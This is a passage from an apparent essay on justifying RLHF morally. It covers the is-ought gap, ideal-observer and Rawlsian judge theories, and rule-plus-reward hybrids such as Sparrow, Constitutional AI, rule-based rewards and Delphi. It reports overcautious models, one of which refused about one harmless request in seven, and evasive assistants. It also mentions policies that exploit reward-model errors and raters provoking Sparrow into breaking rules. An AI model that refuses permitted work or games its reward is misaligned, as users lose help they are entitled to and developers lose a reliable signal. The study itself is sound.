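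The usual response is to refine the claim that an "ought" can't follow from an "is". Singer argues that conclusions like Prior's make no substantive normative claim, and Kim and colleagues say the normative part of such a conclusion is groundless. Charles Pigden treats the gap as one case of a general feature of logic. A valid argument, on his view, can't produce a substantial conclusion about something its premises never mention. For example, premises that don't mention hedgehogs won't yield an interesting conclusion about hedgehogs. On this account, the gap gives no reason to think moral truths are especially mysterious or hard to discover.

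In 1964 John Searle tried another way to derive an "ought" from an "is". He argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. Critics reply that he assumed people ought to keep promises. Even if Searle was right, rating differs from promising, because a contractor who clicks on an answer doesn't place the chatbot or its developer under any obligation.

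In *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There* (2017), Magnus and Mandle argue that logic doesn't settle the dispute. We can describe our practices of inference in a way that forbids moving from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, or in a way that permits it. Which description to adopt is a practical question, and the answer may differ between subjects. For RLHF, there is a good practical reason to require a stated premise, because if developers leave it unstated, no one has a chance to challenge it and the developers can't tell which raters to recruit or what to ask them. The gap doesn't discredit learning from raters, but anyone who claims that raters' choices establish what a chatbot ought to do must state and defend a bridge premise.

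### Four candidate bridge premises

**Machines should do what people prefer.** On this premise, the preference creates the "ought", so raters can be wrong about what the chatbot should do only if they are wrong about their own preferences. The premise suits matters of taste, such as whether a recipe should come as a list. It is much less convincing when one person's preference affects somebody else. The daughter prefers the shopping story, her father might prefer not to be deceived, and the raters know neither of them. An advocate of the premise must make further moral judgments to decide whose preferences count, and probably also to rule out some preferences, such as a wish to humiliate someone.

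**People's judgments are evidence of what is right.** On this premise, raters can be wrong, as witnesses can. If 73 of 100 people judge that the invitation to talk is the better reply, and people are usually reliable about such things, then it probably is better. This premise fits the comparison with science and was the basis for learning from ethicists' labels. It requires that raters judge what is right rather than which reply reads better, and that they don't all make the same mistake.

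**Right is what suitable judges would approve.** On this view, an act is right because suitable judges would approve of it. They therefore couldn't be mistaken in approving of the shopping story, whereas even excellent judges could be if their judgments were only evidence. The raters' actual choices matter only as a guide to what suitable judges would choose. It is hard to say which judges are suitable. "Well informed" is fairly easy to define without moral terms, but "fair" and "kind" are not, and a definition that uses them already contains some of the morality that the judges were supposed to supply.

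A developer might claim only that people have reason to accept how the chatbot behaves because the developer chose that behaviour fairly, just as people who lose an election usually accept the winner without agreeing that the best candidate won. The developer then doesn't have to show that the majority is right about the father. But 40 contractors hired online are not an electorate, and Talat and colleagues object that the users affected by their choices had no vote and no means of appeal.

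These premises can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose that all 27 raters who chose the shopping story had looked after a parent with dementia, and that none of the other 73 had. If the chatbot should do what most people prefer, it should still invite the father to talk. If judgments are evidence, those of the 27 carers may be better evidence. If suitable judges decide what is right, a developer needs to find out what the 73 would choose if they knew what the carers know. And if the result depends on a fair procedure, the carers can object that they had no chance to explain their choice to the others.

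## The reply from competent judges and ideal observers

Suppose again that the 27 raters who chose the shopping story had all looked after a parent with dementia. Many people would trust their choice more than that of the other 73, because carers have seen how each kind of reply affects someone like the father. This suggests an answer to the is-ought objection. The judgments of suitable people in suitable conditions might show something about what a chatbot ought to do, even if preferences in general don't.

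### True judges and ideal observers

Hume, who drew attention to the gap between "is" and "ought", gave an early version of this idea in an essay about art, *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He asks how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects. He answers that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few people qualified to judge, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

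Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that they would have had the better palates even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but would have found it harder to convince anyone. Moral judges usually face the same difficulty, since nothing like the key will show whether the daughter may lie to her father.

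Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, turned the idea of a qualified judge into a theory of what moral words mean. To call an act wrong, on this theory, is to say that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. The observer is imaginary and has six traits, according to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL:

- It knows every nonmoral fact.
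- It can picture all those facts vividly, including what each person involved would experience ("omnipercipience").
- It has no personal interest in the outcome.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- In all other respects it is a normal human being.

The observer knows only nonmoral facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. In the daughter's case, it would know whether her father would see through the story, and it would picture his grief as clearly as hers. Firth said that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this phrase in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that the theory idealises too much.

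### Approval as the standard and approval as evidence

Ideal observers' disapproval might make the shopping story wrong, or it might only be evidence that the story is wrong. Kawall (2006) sets out the first reading in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) rely only on the second in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. Hume's essay gives some support to both. He calls the judges' joint verdict the standard itself, which fits the first reading, but his wine tasters detect something that was already in the barrel, which fits the second.

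On the first reading, the bridge premise is that the right choice is whatever suitable judges would approve. On the second, it is that these judges' approval is evidence of what is right. Either way, the developer must also show that the raters' choices are close to those the judges would make. This claim is mostly factual, so the developer could test parts of it.

The first reading doesn't explain why an imaginary being's reactions should have any authority over the daughter. The second avoids this problem, since evidence can come from anywhere, but its defenders need some reason to think that knowledge and sympathy lead people to correct moral judgments.

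### Rawls's competent judges

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) gives the most detailed account of which judgments to trust. Rawls wants a reasonable method for deciding whose interests should come first when they conflict. He starts with *competent judges* and collects their *considered judgments*, the ones they make in conditions that favour judging well. He then looks for principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same judgments. He calls such a set of principles an *explication*.

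The principles still have to pass some tests. Competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion, and the principles should help settle cases that had puzzled people. A good principle should also overturn some of the judgments it was derived from. For example, people often blame someone for a character trait, then withdraw the blame when reminded that he could not have changed it even if he had chosen to.

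Principles can be used to correct the judges, so Rawls is using the judges' approval as evidence. He compares his method to the study of inductive logic, which starts from the inferences people find convincing in science and daily life and looks for the rules behind them.

As Rawls describes it, a considered judgment states the facts, the conflicting interests and which interest should prevail, but contains no reasons. It is therefore much like a rater's comparison, and critics who object that comparisons omit the rater's reasons would have to object to Rawls's data too. His method supplies reasons at the next stage, because an explication must consist of a few principles in ordinary language that an average competent person can understand. A reward model can reproduce judgments but yields no such principles, whereas MedEthEx's four conditions came much closer to them.

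Jiang and colleagues cite Rawls's procedure as the framework for Delphi and describe it as crowdsourcing moral opinions from a wide variety of people. Their description leaves out most of what Rawls required of the people and their opinions.

### Whether raters are competent judges

Rawls lists four characteristics of a competent judge, beginning with intelligence. He requires only normal intelligence, because he thinks ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant people do. Paid raters should easily meet this condition.

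The next characteristic is knowledge, both of how the world works and of the facts of the case. Raters have the general knowledge, but they usually know only as much about the case as the prompt contains. A rater who reads the daughter's message doesn't learn whether talking about his wife calms or upsets the father, and can't ask.

A competent judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and trying to allow for one's own biases. Some of the people OpenAI and Anthropic selected were probably very reasonable, but neither company tested for it.

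OpenAI's screening of contractors for agreement with its researchers is sensible quality control for a product, but it also makes the moral argument harder. Rawls insists that a judge's competence must not depend on which verdicts she gives, because using her verdicts to support a principle would then be circular. If a company hires people partly because they rank answers as its researchers do, their later agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that the researchers' standards are right.

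The last characteristic is sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. A judge can get it from her own experience, as the carers did, or by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them. She must consider each interest as carefully as if it were her own, and she must not judge the worth of other people's interests by her own preferences. OpenAI asked for something close to the opposite when it told contractors to decide hard cases by asking which answer they themselves would rather get. To answer that question, a contractor imagines being the daughter and doesn't consider the father's interests.

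### Whether comparisons are considered judgments

Even a competent judge can judge badly when frightened or rushed, so Rawls adds seven conditions on the judgment itself.

The judge should have nothing to fear or gain from her decision. Raters meet this standard well when they judge the daughter's case, since they have no stake in her family, but their rankings may affect their own jobs. A contractor who expects the company to check her rankings has a reason to guess what the checker would choose, and one who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to hurry. How much these incentives matter will depend on the contract.

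The third condition requires a real conflict of interests, and Rawls excludes hypothetical cases. He also prefers cases that are familiar and not especially hard. RLHF does fairly well here compared with Delphi or the Moral Machine, since most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers. But many requests, such as those for summaries, involve no conflict between people, and the daughter's request may be too hard to be a good starting point.

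RLHF fails the fourth condition most clearly. Rawls requires a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair opportunity for everyone concerned to state their side. A rater only reads the prompt and the answers, and she hears nothing from the father. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent a few seconds on each comparison, which would be far too little time for a moral dilemma. More time would help a rater think, but it would not give her any new facts.

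Rawls also requires the judge to feel certain. The standard loss for a reward model gives a hesitant choice the same weight as a confident one. Christiano and colleagues provided a "can't tell" button, but this helps only if raters are willing to use it.

The sixth condition is stability: competent judges should mostly give the same verdict on similar cases at different times. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it could not check this for each case. There is also some evidence that people's moral choices are easy to shift. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment at Duke University in which Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people random assessments of their moral outlook, then asked them to choose between pairs of patients who needed a kidney. When a supposed AI told people that they would care more about life expectancy, they went on to favour patients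 with a higher life expectancy.

Stability also matters for the 73 to 27 split over the daughter's request. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it, so he would probably set this judgment aside. RLHF keeps it, and the trained policy may then give the majority's answer almost every time.

Finally, the judgment must be intuitive, which for Rawls means that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles. She may still think for a long time and use common-sense rules such as keeping promises. Rawls adds this condition because a judgment reached by applying a principle cannot be used to test that principle. A rater who follows written instructions to put truthfulness first therefore provides no evidence that truthfulness should come first.

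Developers could fix some of these failures cheaply by asking several raters, asking them again later, recording their confidence and paying them by the hour. Investigating each case and hearing from the people involved would cost much more. The last condition is difficult to meet because detailed instructions are an obvious way to make raters agree more often. The extra agreement then comes partly from the instructions and is weaker evidence of what the raters themselves think is right.

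### Proposals for correcting people's judgments

A developer might try to predict what ordinary people would say if they judged better, instead of finding better judges. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose this for kidney transplants. A surgeon told them about a call at three in the morning, when he was half asleep and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

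Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for ignorance, confusion and partiality, so they require their ideal observers to be informed, rational and impartial. They borrow the idea of correcting public opinion from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They say a study by Sarat and Vidmar confirmed this in 1976. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's own method uses surveys to find which features of patients people consider morally relevant, then uses machine learning to predict people's judgments.

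They hope a computer will avoid many human errors because it doesn't forget facts or get angry. Even if so, it could still learn to predict angry people's judgments, so something else has to correct them. The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney* describes an early kidney algorithm from this research. Nearly 300 workers on Mechanical Turk chose between hypothetical patients, and the algorithm adopted the weights implied by their choices. It favoured young people who drank occasionally and had never had cancer. The article describes no step that corrects the choices for what the workers did not know.

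A developer could estimate such a correction by experiment. For example, half of a large group of raters, chosen at random, could read accounts by carers before comparing the two replies to the daughter. If they chose the shopping story much more often than the other half, the developer would have some idea of what the others would choose if they knew more. Comparing carers with everyone else would be less reliable, because carers may differ from other people in more than what they know.

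*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017) proposes an advisor that would correct one person at a time. Like Firth's observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would take the user's own principles and values into account. If the daughter thought that candour usually matters more than comfort, the advisor could help her see what that implies for her father. Its bridge premise, that she ought to act on her own values after careful reflection, is more modest than Firth's. This is attractive when the decision is hers alone, but her father also has an interest in the answer, and her values might not give that interest enough weight.

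Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed something much more ambitious in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were, and that it should act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. Nobody yet knows how to compute those wishes, and raters' comparisons would be at most a small part of the evidence for them.

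### Objections to idealised judges

Critics say that choosing the judge's traits already requires a moral view. Rawls replies that he chose traits that generally help people gain knowledge, whereas some ideologies reserve moral knowledge for one race or class. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that most people already reject judgments based on ignorance, confusion or bias, at least when someone else makes them. Correcting for these errors therefore holds people to their own standards.

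These replies work well for ignorance and confusion but less well for partiality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouring one's family as a bias, while many people think they have special duties to their parents. Kawall partly answers this by arguing that an impartial observer can still approve when someone favours the people she loves. But somebody must also decide whose interests the judge should weigh impartially. Ben-Moshe discusses the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, an imagined bystander whom people construct from their experience of judging and being judged. In a slaveholding society, this bystander might weigh only the interests of free people. Ben-Moshe thinks a more fully developed spectator would include everyone whom an action affects. That is surely right, but it is a moral position, and a developer who relies on it should defend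 it as one.

Ideal observers might also disagree with one another. Hume accepted that some differences of taste are blameless, since a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. In ethics, the philosopher Thomas Carson argued that if ideal observers agree on only some issues, there are objective answers to those and none to the rest. They might all condemn slavery but disagree about comforting lies. The theory would then not determine which reply the chatbot should give the daughter, and a developer who trained it to prefer one reply would need some other justification.

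A third objection is that nobody can know how an ideal observer would react. Kawall replies that people can predict a reaction without sharing the observer's point of view, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having sonar. An ideal observer could judge a white lie by the weather on a distant planet, but there is no reason to expect this, and the wisest people we know don't judge that way. He suggests using such people as guides, and gives the example of Dorothy Day, who spent much of her life among the poor and set up a house for homeless people in New York during the Great Depression.

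Kawall's answer is convincing for easy cases. He also says that people can have moral knowledge when their predictions are reliable, even if they cannot prove that they are. That may be enough for the daughter, but a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people should be able to give them some evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a deeper difficulty. It criticises theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed, and argues that some experiences depend on not having had others, so no single mind could fully grasp them all at once. The father's grief may be one of these experiences. He hears of his wife's death with no memory of having heard before, and an observer who forgets nothing might not be able to experience the news as he does. Rawls's judges largely escape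 this objection because they need only ordinary knowledge and a good imagination.

No reward model has ever learned from an ideal judge, and a perfect description of one would not change that. Every comparison in a reward model's training data is a choice by an actual rater or another AI model, and developers check the model's accuracy against more choices of the same kind. High accuracy on that test does not show that the model would predict what the raters would choose with better information or more time.

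Scientists often draw conclusions about conditions they cannot produce. They can work out, for example, how an object would move without friction by measuring its motion on smoother and smoother surfaces. A developer could similarly give raters more and more time and information and see whether their choices settle. The developer would have to record the conditions of each comparison, which the standard reward model leaves out. The raters' choices might also never settle, if one carer's account moved them towards the shopping story and the next carer's account moved them back.

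## The reply that adds explicit principles to the learned reward

Developers who can't find ideal judges can write down a principle and include it in the training. The daughter's chatbot could then keep learning from raters but also have a rule against writing falsehoods for one person to tell another.

The best argument for this hybrid is that a principle can correct a mistake that raters share. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. When raters ranked replies to people who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help a user in another country. Adding raters with the same habit would only have strengthened the reward model's preference for those replies. A developer who notices the problem can fix it by adding a one-sentence principle about where the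 user lives.

People can also read a principle and dispute it, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what they imply. And a principle applies to requests that no rater has seen. For example, a rule against giving financial advice covers a type of investment that doesn't exist yet, as long as the system recognises the advice as financial.

Anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, even if they stay hidden. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "constitutional" partly to make this point.

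Principles can enter training at several places, and the place affects how easily raters' preferences can still override them.

### Raters who check one rule at a time

In 2022, DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot designed to answer factual questions. It learned from raters who judged the overall quality of its replies and whether they broke specific rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. For example, Sparrow must not make threats, claim to have feelings or offer financial advice.

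Raters picked the best of several replies, as in ordinary RLHF. In a separate task, they saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The team trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgments. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, with small adjustments for valid and concise answers.

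Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When the team trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its answers much more than the original model's, but it broke the rules more often. So raters' preferences did conflict with the rules, and the rule scores made a difference.

Specific rules also made raters more consistent. Two raters judged each of 1,078 conversations in which people had tried to provoke either a violation of one particular rule or harmful statements in general. Agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for harm in general, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier trained on the specific rules also detected violations better than one trained on a general label, and it needed less data. But asking people to provoke harmful statements in general still turned up at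 least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

Training reduced Sparrow's violations of some rules, but not of those against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules because they wanted to protect raters from distressing material, and Sparrow could often find web pages that supported a bad answer. Many of the people who supplied preferences had also never worked with the rules, so they may have preferred answers that broke them.

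Another limit is that each rule applies to one answer at a time, so checking answers against it can't reveal a pattern across thousands of them. The rule against stereotypes forbids statements such as "women don't make good scientists", but a chatbot could obey it in every conversation and still hardly ever mention a woman when asked about great scientists. Glaese and colleagues measured this kind of bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers are equally common. On one set of ambiguous questions, the average rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 afterwards.

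### An AI judge that applies written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI went further and removed human raters from judgments about harm. It used a constitution, a list of roughly ten principles in plain English, at two points in training.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. One person asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it accordingly. The new version explained that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers repeated this with principles drawn at random, then trained a model to imitate the final versions.

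In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a given principle. These choices replaced raters' comparisons about harm. The team combined the AI judge's choices with human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a single reward model to both, and trained the policy as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human labels. It was also less evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive answers to bad requests, while the new model engaged with the request and explained its objection. The evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison partly measured how well the model met its makers' own standard.

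The constitution is easy to read, but its effect on a particular answer is harder to trace because the team fitted one reward model to both kinds of comparison. A score doesn't show how much came from a principle and how much from the raters' view of what was helpful. Broad principles also leave a lot to the AI judge. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful response makes the meaning of harm depend on the judge. If the judge rates comforting lies as harmless, the constitution won't prevent the shopping story.

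### Rule scores added to the reward

OpenAI's method from 2024 keeps the rules separate from the learned reward until the last step. Mu and colleagues broke their policy on unsafe requests into simple statements about an answer, each of them true or false. "Contains a short apology" is one, and "contains judgmental language" is another. A language model acting as a grader reads the answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then

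total(answer) = *r*(answer) + *w*₁φ₁(answer) + *w*₂φ₂(answer) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(answer)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward model's score. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of them, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature adds or subtracts. If a developer gave "contains a falsehood meant for a third person" a weight of −2, and the grader were 90% sure that the shopping story fitted the description, the story would lose 1.8 points.

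The team could set the weights by hand but mostly fitted them to examples. For each prompt, a model wrote one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one that was unacceptable, and the policy determined their order. The fitting procedure then minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + total(worse answer) − total(better answer))

over pairs of these answers. This is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, so a laptop could fit them in minutes. People had to label just 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

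Researchers on the team compared three large models without knowing which model had written which answer:

| How the model learned about safety | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons about helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Added human comparisons about safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Added rule scores | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

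The model trained on human safety comparisons was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. An earlier version had refused all of them. The raters had recorded too few cases in which a refusal was the bad answer, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. The team had to add refusals to the data by hand to correct this.

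The combined score reflects a value judgment, because it treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as about equally bad. A company that considered one unsafe answer worse than a hundred needless refusals would choose the model trained on human comparisons. The model trained with rules also scores only slightly higher than the model with no safety training, in a test with only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal. Its advantage is much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where an automated check found that rule scores raised the share of acceptable answers from 69% to 96%.

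The best evidence that rules can correct for biased data comes from a further experiment, in which the team added the rule scores to the reward model that had learned to be overcautious from human comparisons. The resulting policy's needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points, and the team did not have to collect the comparisons again.

These rules covered behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as an apology or a refusal. Even so, the grader had to be a large model. The largest one classified the statements correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as judging an essay, where it is difficult to say in advance what makes one good. Deception is probably harder to judge than an apology but easier than the quality of an essay. A grader could easily recognise that the claim that the wife is out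 shopping is false, but it might misjudge a reply such as "she isn't here at the moment", which is true but misleading.

### Rules as an input, and rules from a machine

Sparrow's rule model reads the rule as well as the conversation, so one network could check all 23 rules. A developer could also give such a network a new rule without retraining it, though a network trained on 23 rules might not apply another correctly.

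The more recent *AutoRule* (2025) automates the writing of rules too, extracting them from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and using them as part of the reward. It reports better results on tests of following instructions, and some protection against policies that exploit errors in the reward model. The extracted rules agreed well with the preference data, which is a good sign if the aim is to predict preferences more reliably. But rules that match the raters' choices are unlikely to correct the raters' prejudices. They may still help people find those prejudices, since a rule is much easier to inspect than a reward model.

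These methods show what is possible, but all except *AutoRule* date from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how companies train the chatbots of 2026.

### How much breaking a rule should cost

Adding rule scores to a learned reward requires someone to decide how much each rule counts. Suppose a new group of raters likes the shopping story, and their reward model gives it 2.0 and the invitation to talk 1.4. The story breaks the rule against writing falsehoods. A penalty of 0.5 lowers its score to 1.5, still above the invitation's, but a penalty of 1 lowers it to 1.0, which is below. The rule and the raters are the same in both cases, so the size of the penalty determines which reply the daughter gets, and the developer has to justify it.

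The formula that links scores to raters' choices can convert a penalty into the size of the majority it would overrule. A gap of 0.6 corresponds to about 65% of raters preferring the story, so any penalty above 0.6 would overrule them. A penalty of 1 would overrule a majority of up to 73%, and a penalty of 3 a majority of up to 95%. Choosing a penalty of 1 therefore sets a rule that the chatbot should not write falsehoods unless more than 73% of raters would like it to. Few people would defend that rule as a moral principle, but every finite penalty implies a similar rule with a different percentage.

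Even a penalty that reverses the ranking may leave the behaviour in place. After a penalty of 1, the invitation scores 0.4 higher than the shopping story. But if the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and the weight on drifting away from it is 1, the trained policy still produces the shopping story 40% of the time. With a drift weight of 0.1, this falls to about 2%.

Fitting the weights to examples, as OpenAI did, spares developers from choosing them directly. Developers must still decide which example answers are better, and the fitted weights are only as justified as that ranking. Hand-set weights generally made the model refuse more harmless requests than the fitted weights did, though they could also make it safer.

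Sparrow's training reward used the average of the rule scores. If Sparrow certainly broke one of 23 rules and certainly kept the others, that average would fall only from 1 to 0.96 before the system rescaled it, and an answer that raters liked could easily make up the difference. To choose among several finished answers, however, the system multiplied the rule scores together, took the 23rd root and multiplied the result by a preference score between 0 and 1. A violation that is certain makes this total zero, however much raters would like the answer. But classifiers are rarely certain, and a likely violation lowers the total much less. If the probability that Sparrow kept one rule is 1% and it certainly kept the others, the answer loses only 18% of its score.

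A developer who wants a rule that nothing can outweigh could discard every answer that breaks it and use the learned reward to choose among the rest. The raters' preferences would then never justify a violation, but the grader's errors would do more harm, since a good answer that it wrongly flagged would be discarded whatever its merits. Two such rules could together exclude every available answer, which is roughly what happened to Asimov's motionless robot. An absolute ban on falsehoods would forbid lying even to the gunman who asks where your spouse is.

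Some options fall between these extremes. MedEthEx treated a patient's refusal as decisive only if it was fully autonomous. A chatbot's rule against lying could likewise be absolute when a lie would cost someone money, but weighed against other considerations when a lie would spare someone grief. A developer would have to defend that distinction too, but could at least do so in words other people can understand.

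### Adding principles to Delphi

Machine ethicists have tried similar combinations on Delphi, the program that predicts ordinary Americans' moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues built two, taking the idea from Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

For Delphi+, the Delphi team selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the public version, many of them about race, gender or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers looked at each query and corrected Delphi's answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then added these judgments to the training data and retrained the model. On the 8,094 statements about human rights, the failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, or from about 105 statements to 57. When the statements said that people *should* have a right, the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%.

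Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation to a top-down method, which is fair because no principle appears in the training. A concern for justice guided the choice of questions, but the crowd still supplied the answers. The result suggests that some of Delphi's prejudice came from gaps in its data rather than from what crowdworkers believe when asked directly. If the crowd itself is prejudiced, asking more questions of this kind would add more of that prejudice to the data.

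Delphi-Hybrid uses ten explicit moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, who thought that most thoughtful people follow them implicitly. They include rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The program applies them to cases such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". A person sees at once that the benefit is trivial compared with the harm, but Delphi can misjudge such cases because of the pleasant part of the sentence.

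The program first splits the sentence into parts and has GPT-3 paraphrase it. Delphi judges the original, the parts and the paraphrases. Another language model lists what the act would probably involve, such as people dying, and the program checks this list against Gert's rules. All the verdicts become points in a *moral constraint graph*, where a line joins any two that are logically inconsistent, such as "the act is fine" and "the act is a forbidden killing". An algorithm then looks for the set of verdicts that keeps as much total weight and removes as many inconsistencies as possible. The program's answer is the majority verdict among those that remain.

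On a set of morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate, but it was 2.0% less accurate on ordinary cases from the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, though the graph also shows which verdicts led to the answer, so a person can find a faulty rule and change it.

Gert's rules have less authority in this system than the word "constraint" suggests. Delphi's verdict on the original sentence has a weight of 3, and each verdict from a rule has a weight of 1. In a graph with nothing else in it, four rule verdicts would have to contradict Delphi's to outweigh it. The team chose these weights because they worked best on development data, where it measured accuracy by agreement with the annotators' majority verdicts. The weight of the rules therefore depended on how much they helped the program predict people's judgments. This is a sensible way to build a better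 predictor, but it gives the rules no power to correct a judgment that most annotators share.

### Rewards defined by moral theories

Tennant and colleagues discuss designs that combine top-down principles with bottom-up learning. A moral theory defines the reward, and the agent learns from experience how to earn it.

For example, in a simple game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If one betrays a cooperator, the betrayer gets 4 and the victim 1, and if both betray, they get 2 each. An agent rewarded with its own points learns to betray, because that earns one point more whatever the other player does. A utilitarian designer could instead reward it with the sum of both players' points. Cooperating with a cooperator then earns 6 instead of 5, and cooperating with a betrayer earns 5 instead of 4, so the agent learns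 to cooperate every time. A designer who thinks in terms of duties could subtract points whenever the agent betrays a player who cooperated in the previous round. This penalty gives the agent a reason to cooperate with someone who has just cooperated, but not with someone who has just betrayed it.

The two theories lead to different behaviour, and anyone can see from the reward which theory the designer chose. This avoids the uncertainty about whether a rater was judging morality or style. This approach works well in a game because the rules set what every outcome is worth to each player. Nobody has such numbers for the father's grief or the daughter's relief, so a designer using the utilitarian reward in a chatbot would have to estimate them, as JEREMY's users did, or learn them from people.

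### Principles that leave only facts to learning

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson separate principles from learning most strictly. In their hybrid, an ethical principle produces a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for an action to be ethical. Learning from data only helps to find out whether that statement is true.

The principle applies to an *action plan*, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. One of their examples is a man who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. His plan must pass Hooker and Kim's consistency requirement, here called the *generalisation principle*. In symbols, where *C* stands for the reasons, *A* for the action and *a* for the agent:

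◇ₐ P( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

*P* means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe it. The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the action. The formula therefore requires that the thief can rationally believe in a world where everyone steals when they want something and can get away with it, and where he can still get away with it himself. He can't believe this, because shops in that world would lock up their watches. The formula comes from ethical theory, but how shops would react is an empirical question that a program could answer by surveying shopkeepers.

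Kim and colleagues add two other principles. One requires an action to produce at least as much total benefit as any other permissible action. People's opinions can matter a great deal when applying this principle. In some places, drivers expect others to pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere, the same manoeuvre would cause accidents. A self-driving car should therefore behave differently in the two places, although the principle is the same. The car has to learn what local drivers expect because those expectations affect who gets hurt, not because the drivers' approval itself makes an action right.

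The remaining principle forbids interfering with another person's ethical plans without informed consent. It permits some coercion. If a man steps off the kerb without noticing a car, a passer-by may pull him back, because he planned to cross only if nothing was coming.

The daughter's plan might be to tell her father a comforting falsehood whenever the truth would hurt him and he would soon forget it. This plan could pass the generalisation test if people with dementia would still believe their families even when such stories were common, which is a question for research. The autonomy test is harder to pass. If her father would want to mourn his wife on learning that she had died, the story arguably prevents him from doing so without his consent. But if someone describes his plan as wanting to know that his wife is safe, the interference is less obvious. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that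 whether coercion violates autonomy can depend on exactly how a plan is formulated, and a learning system couldn't simply look up which of these two descriptions to use.

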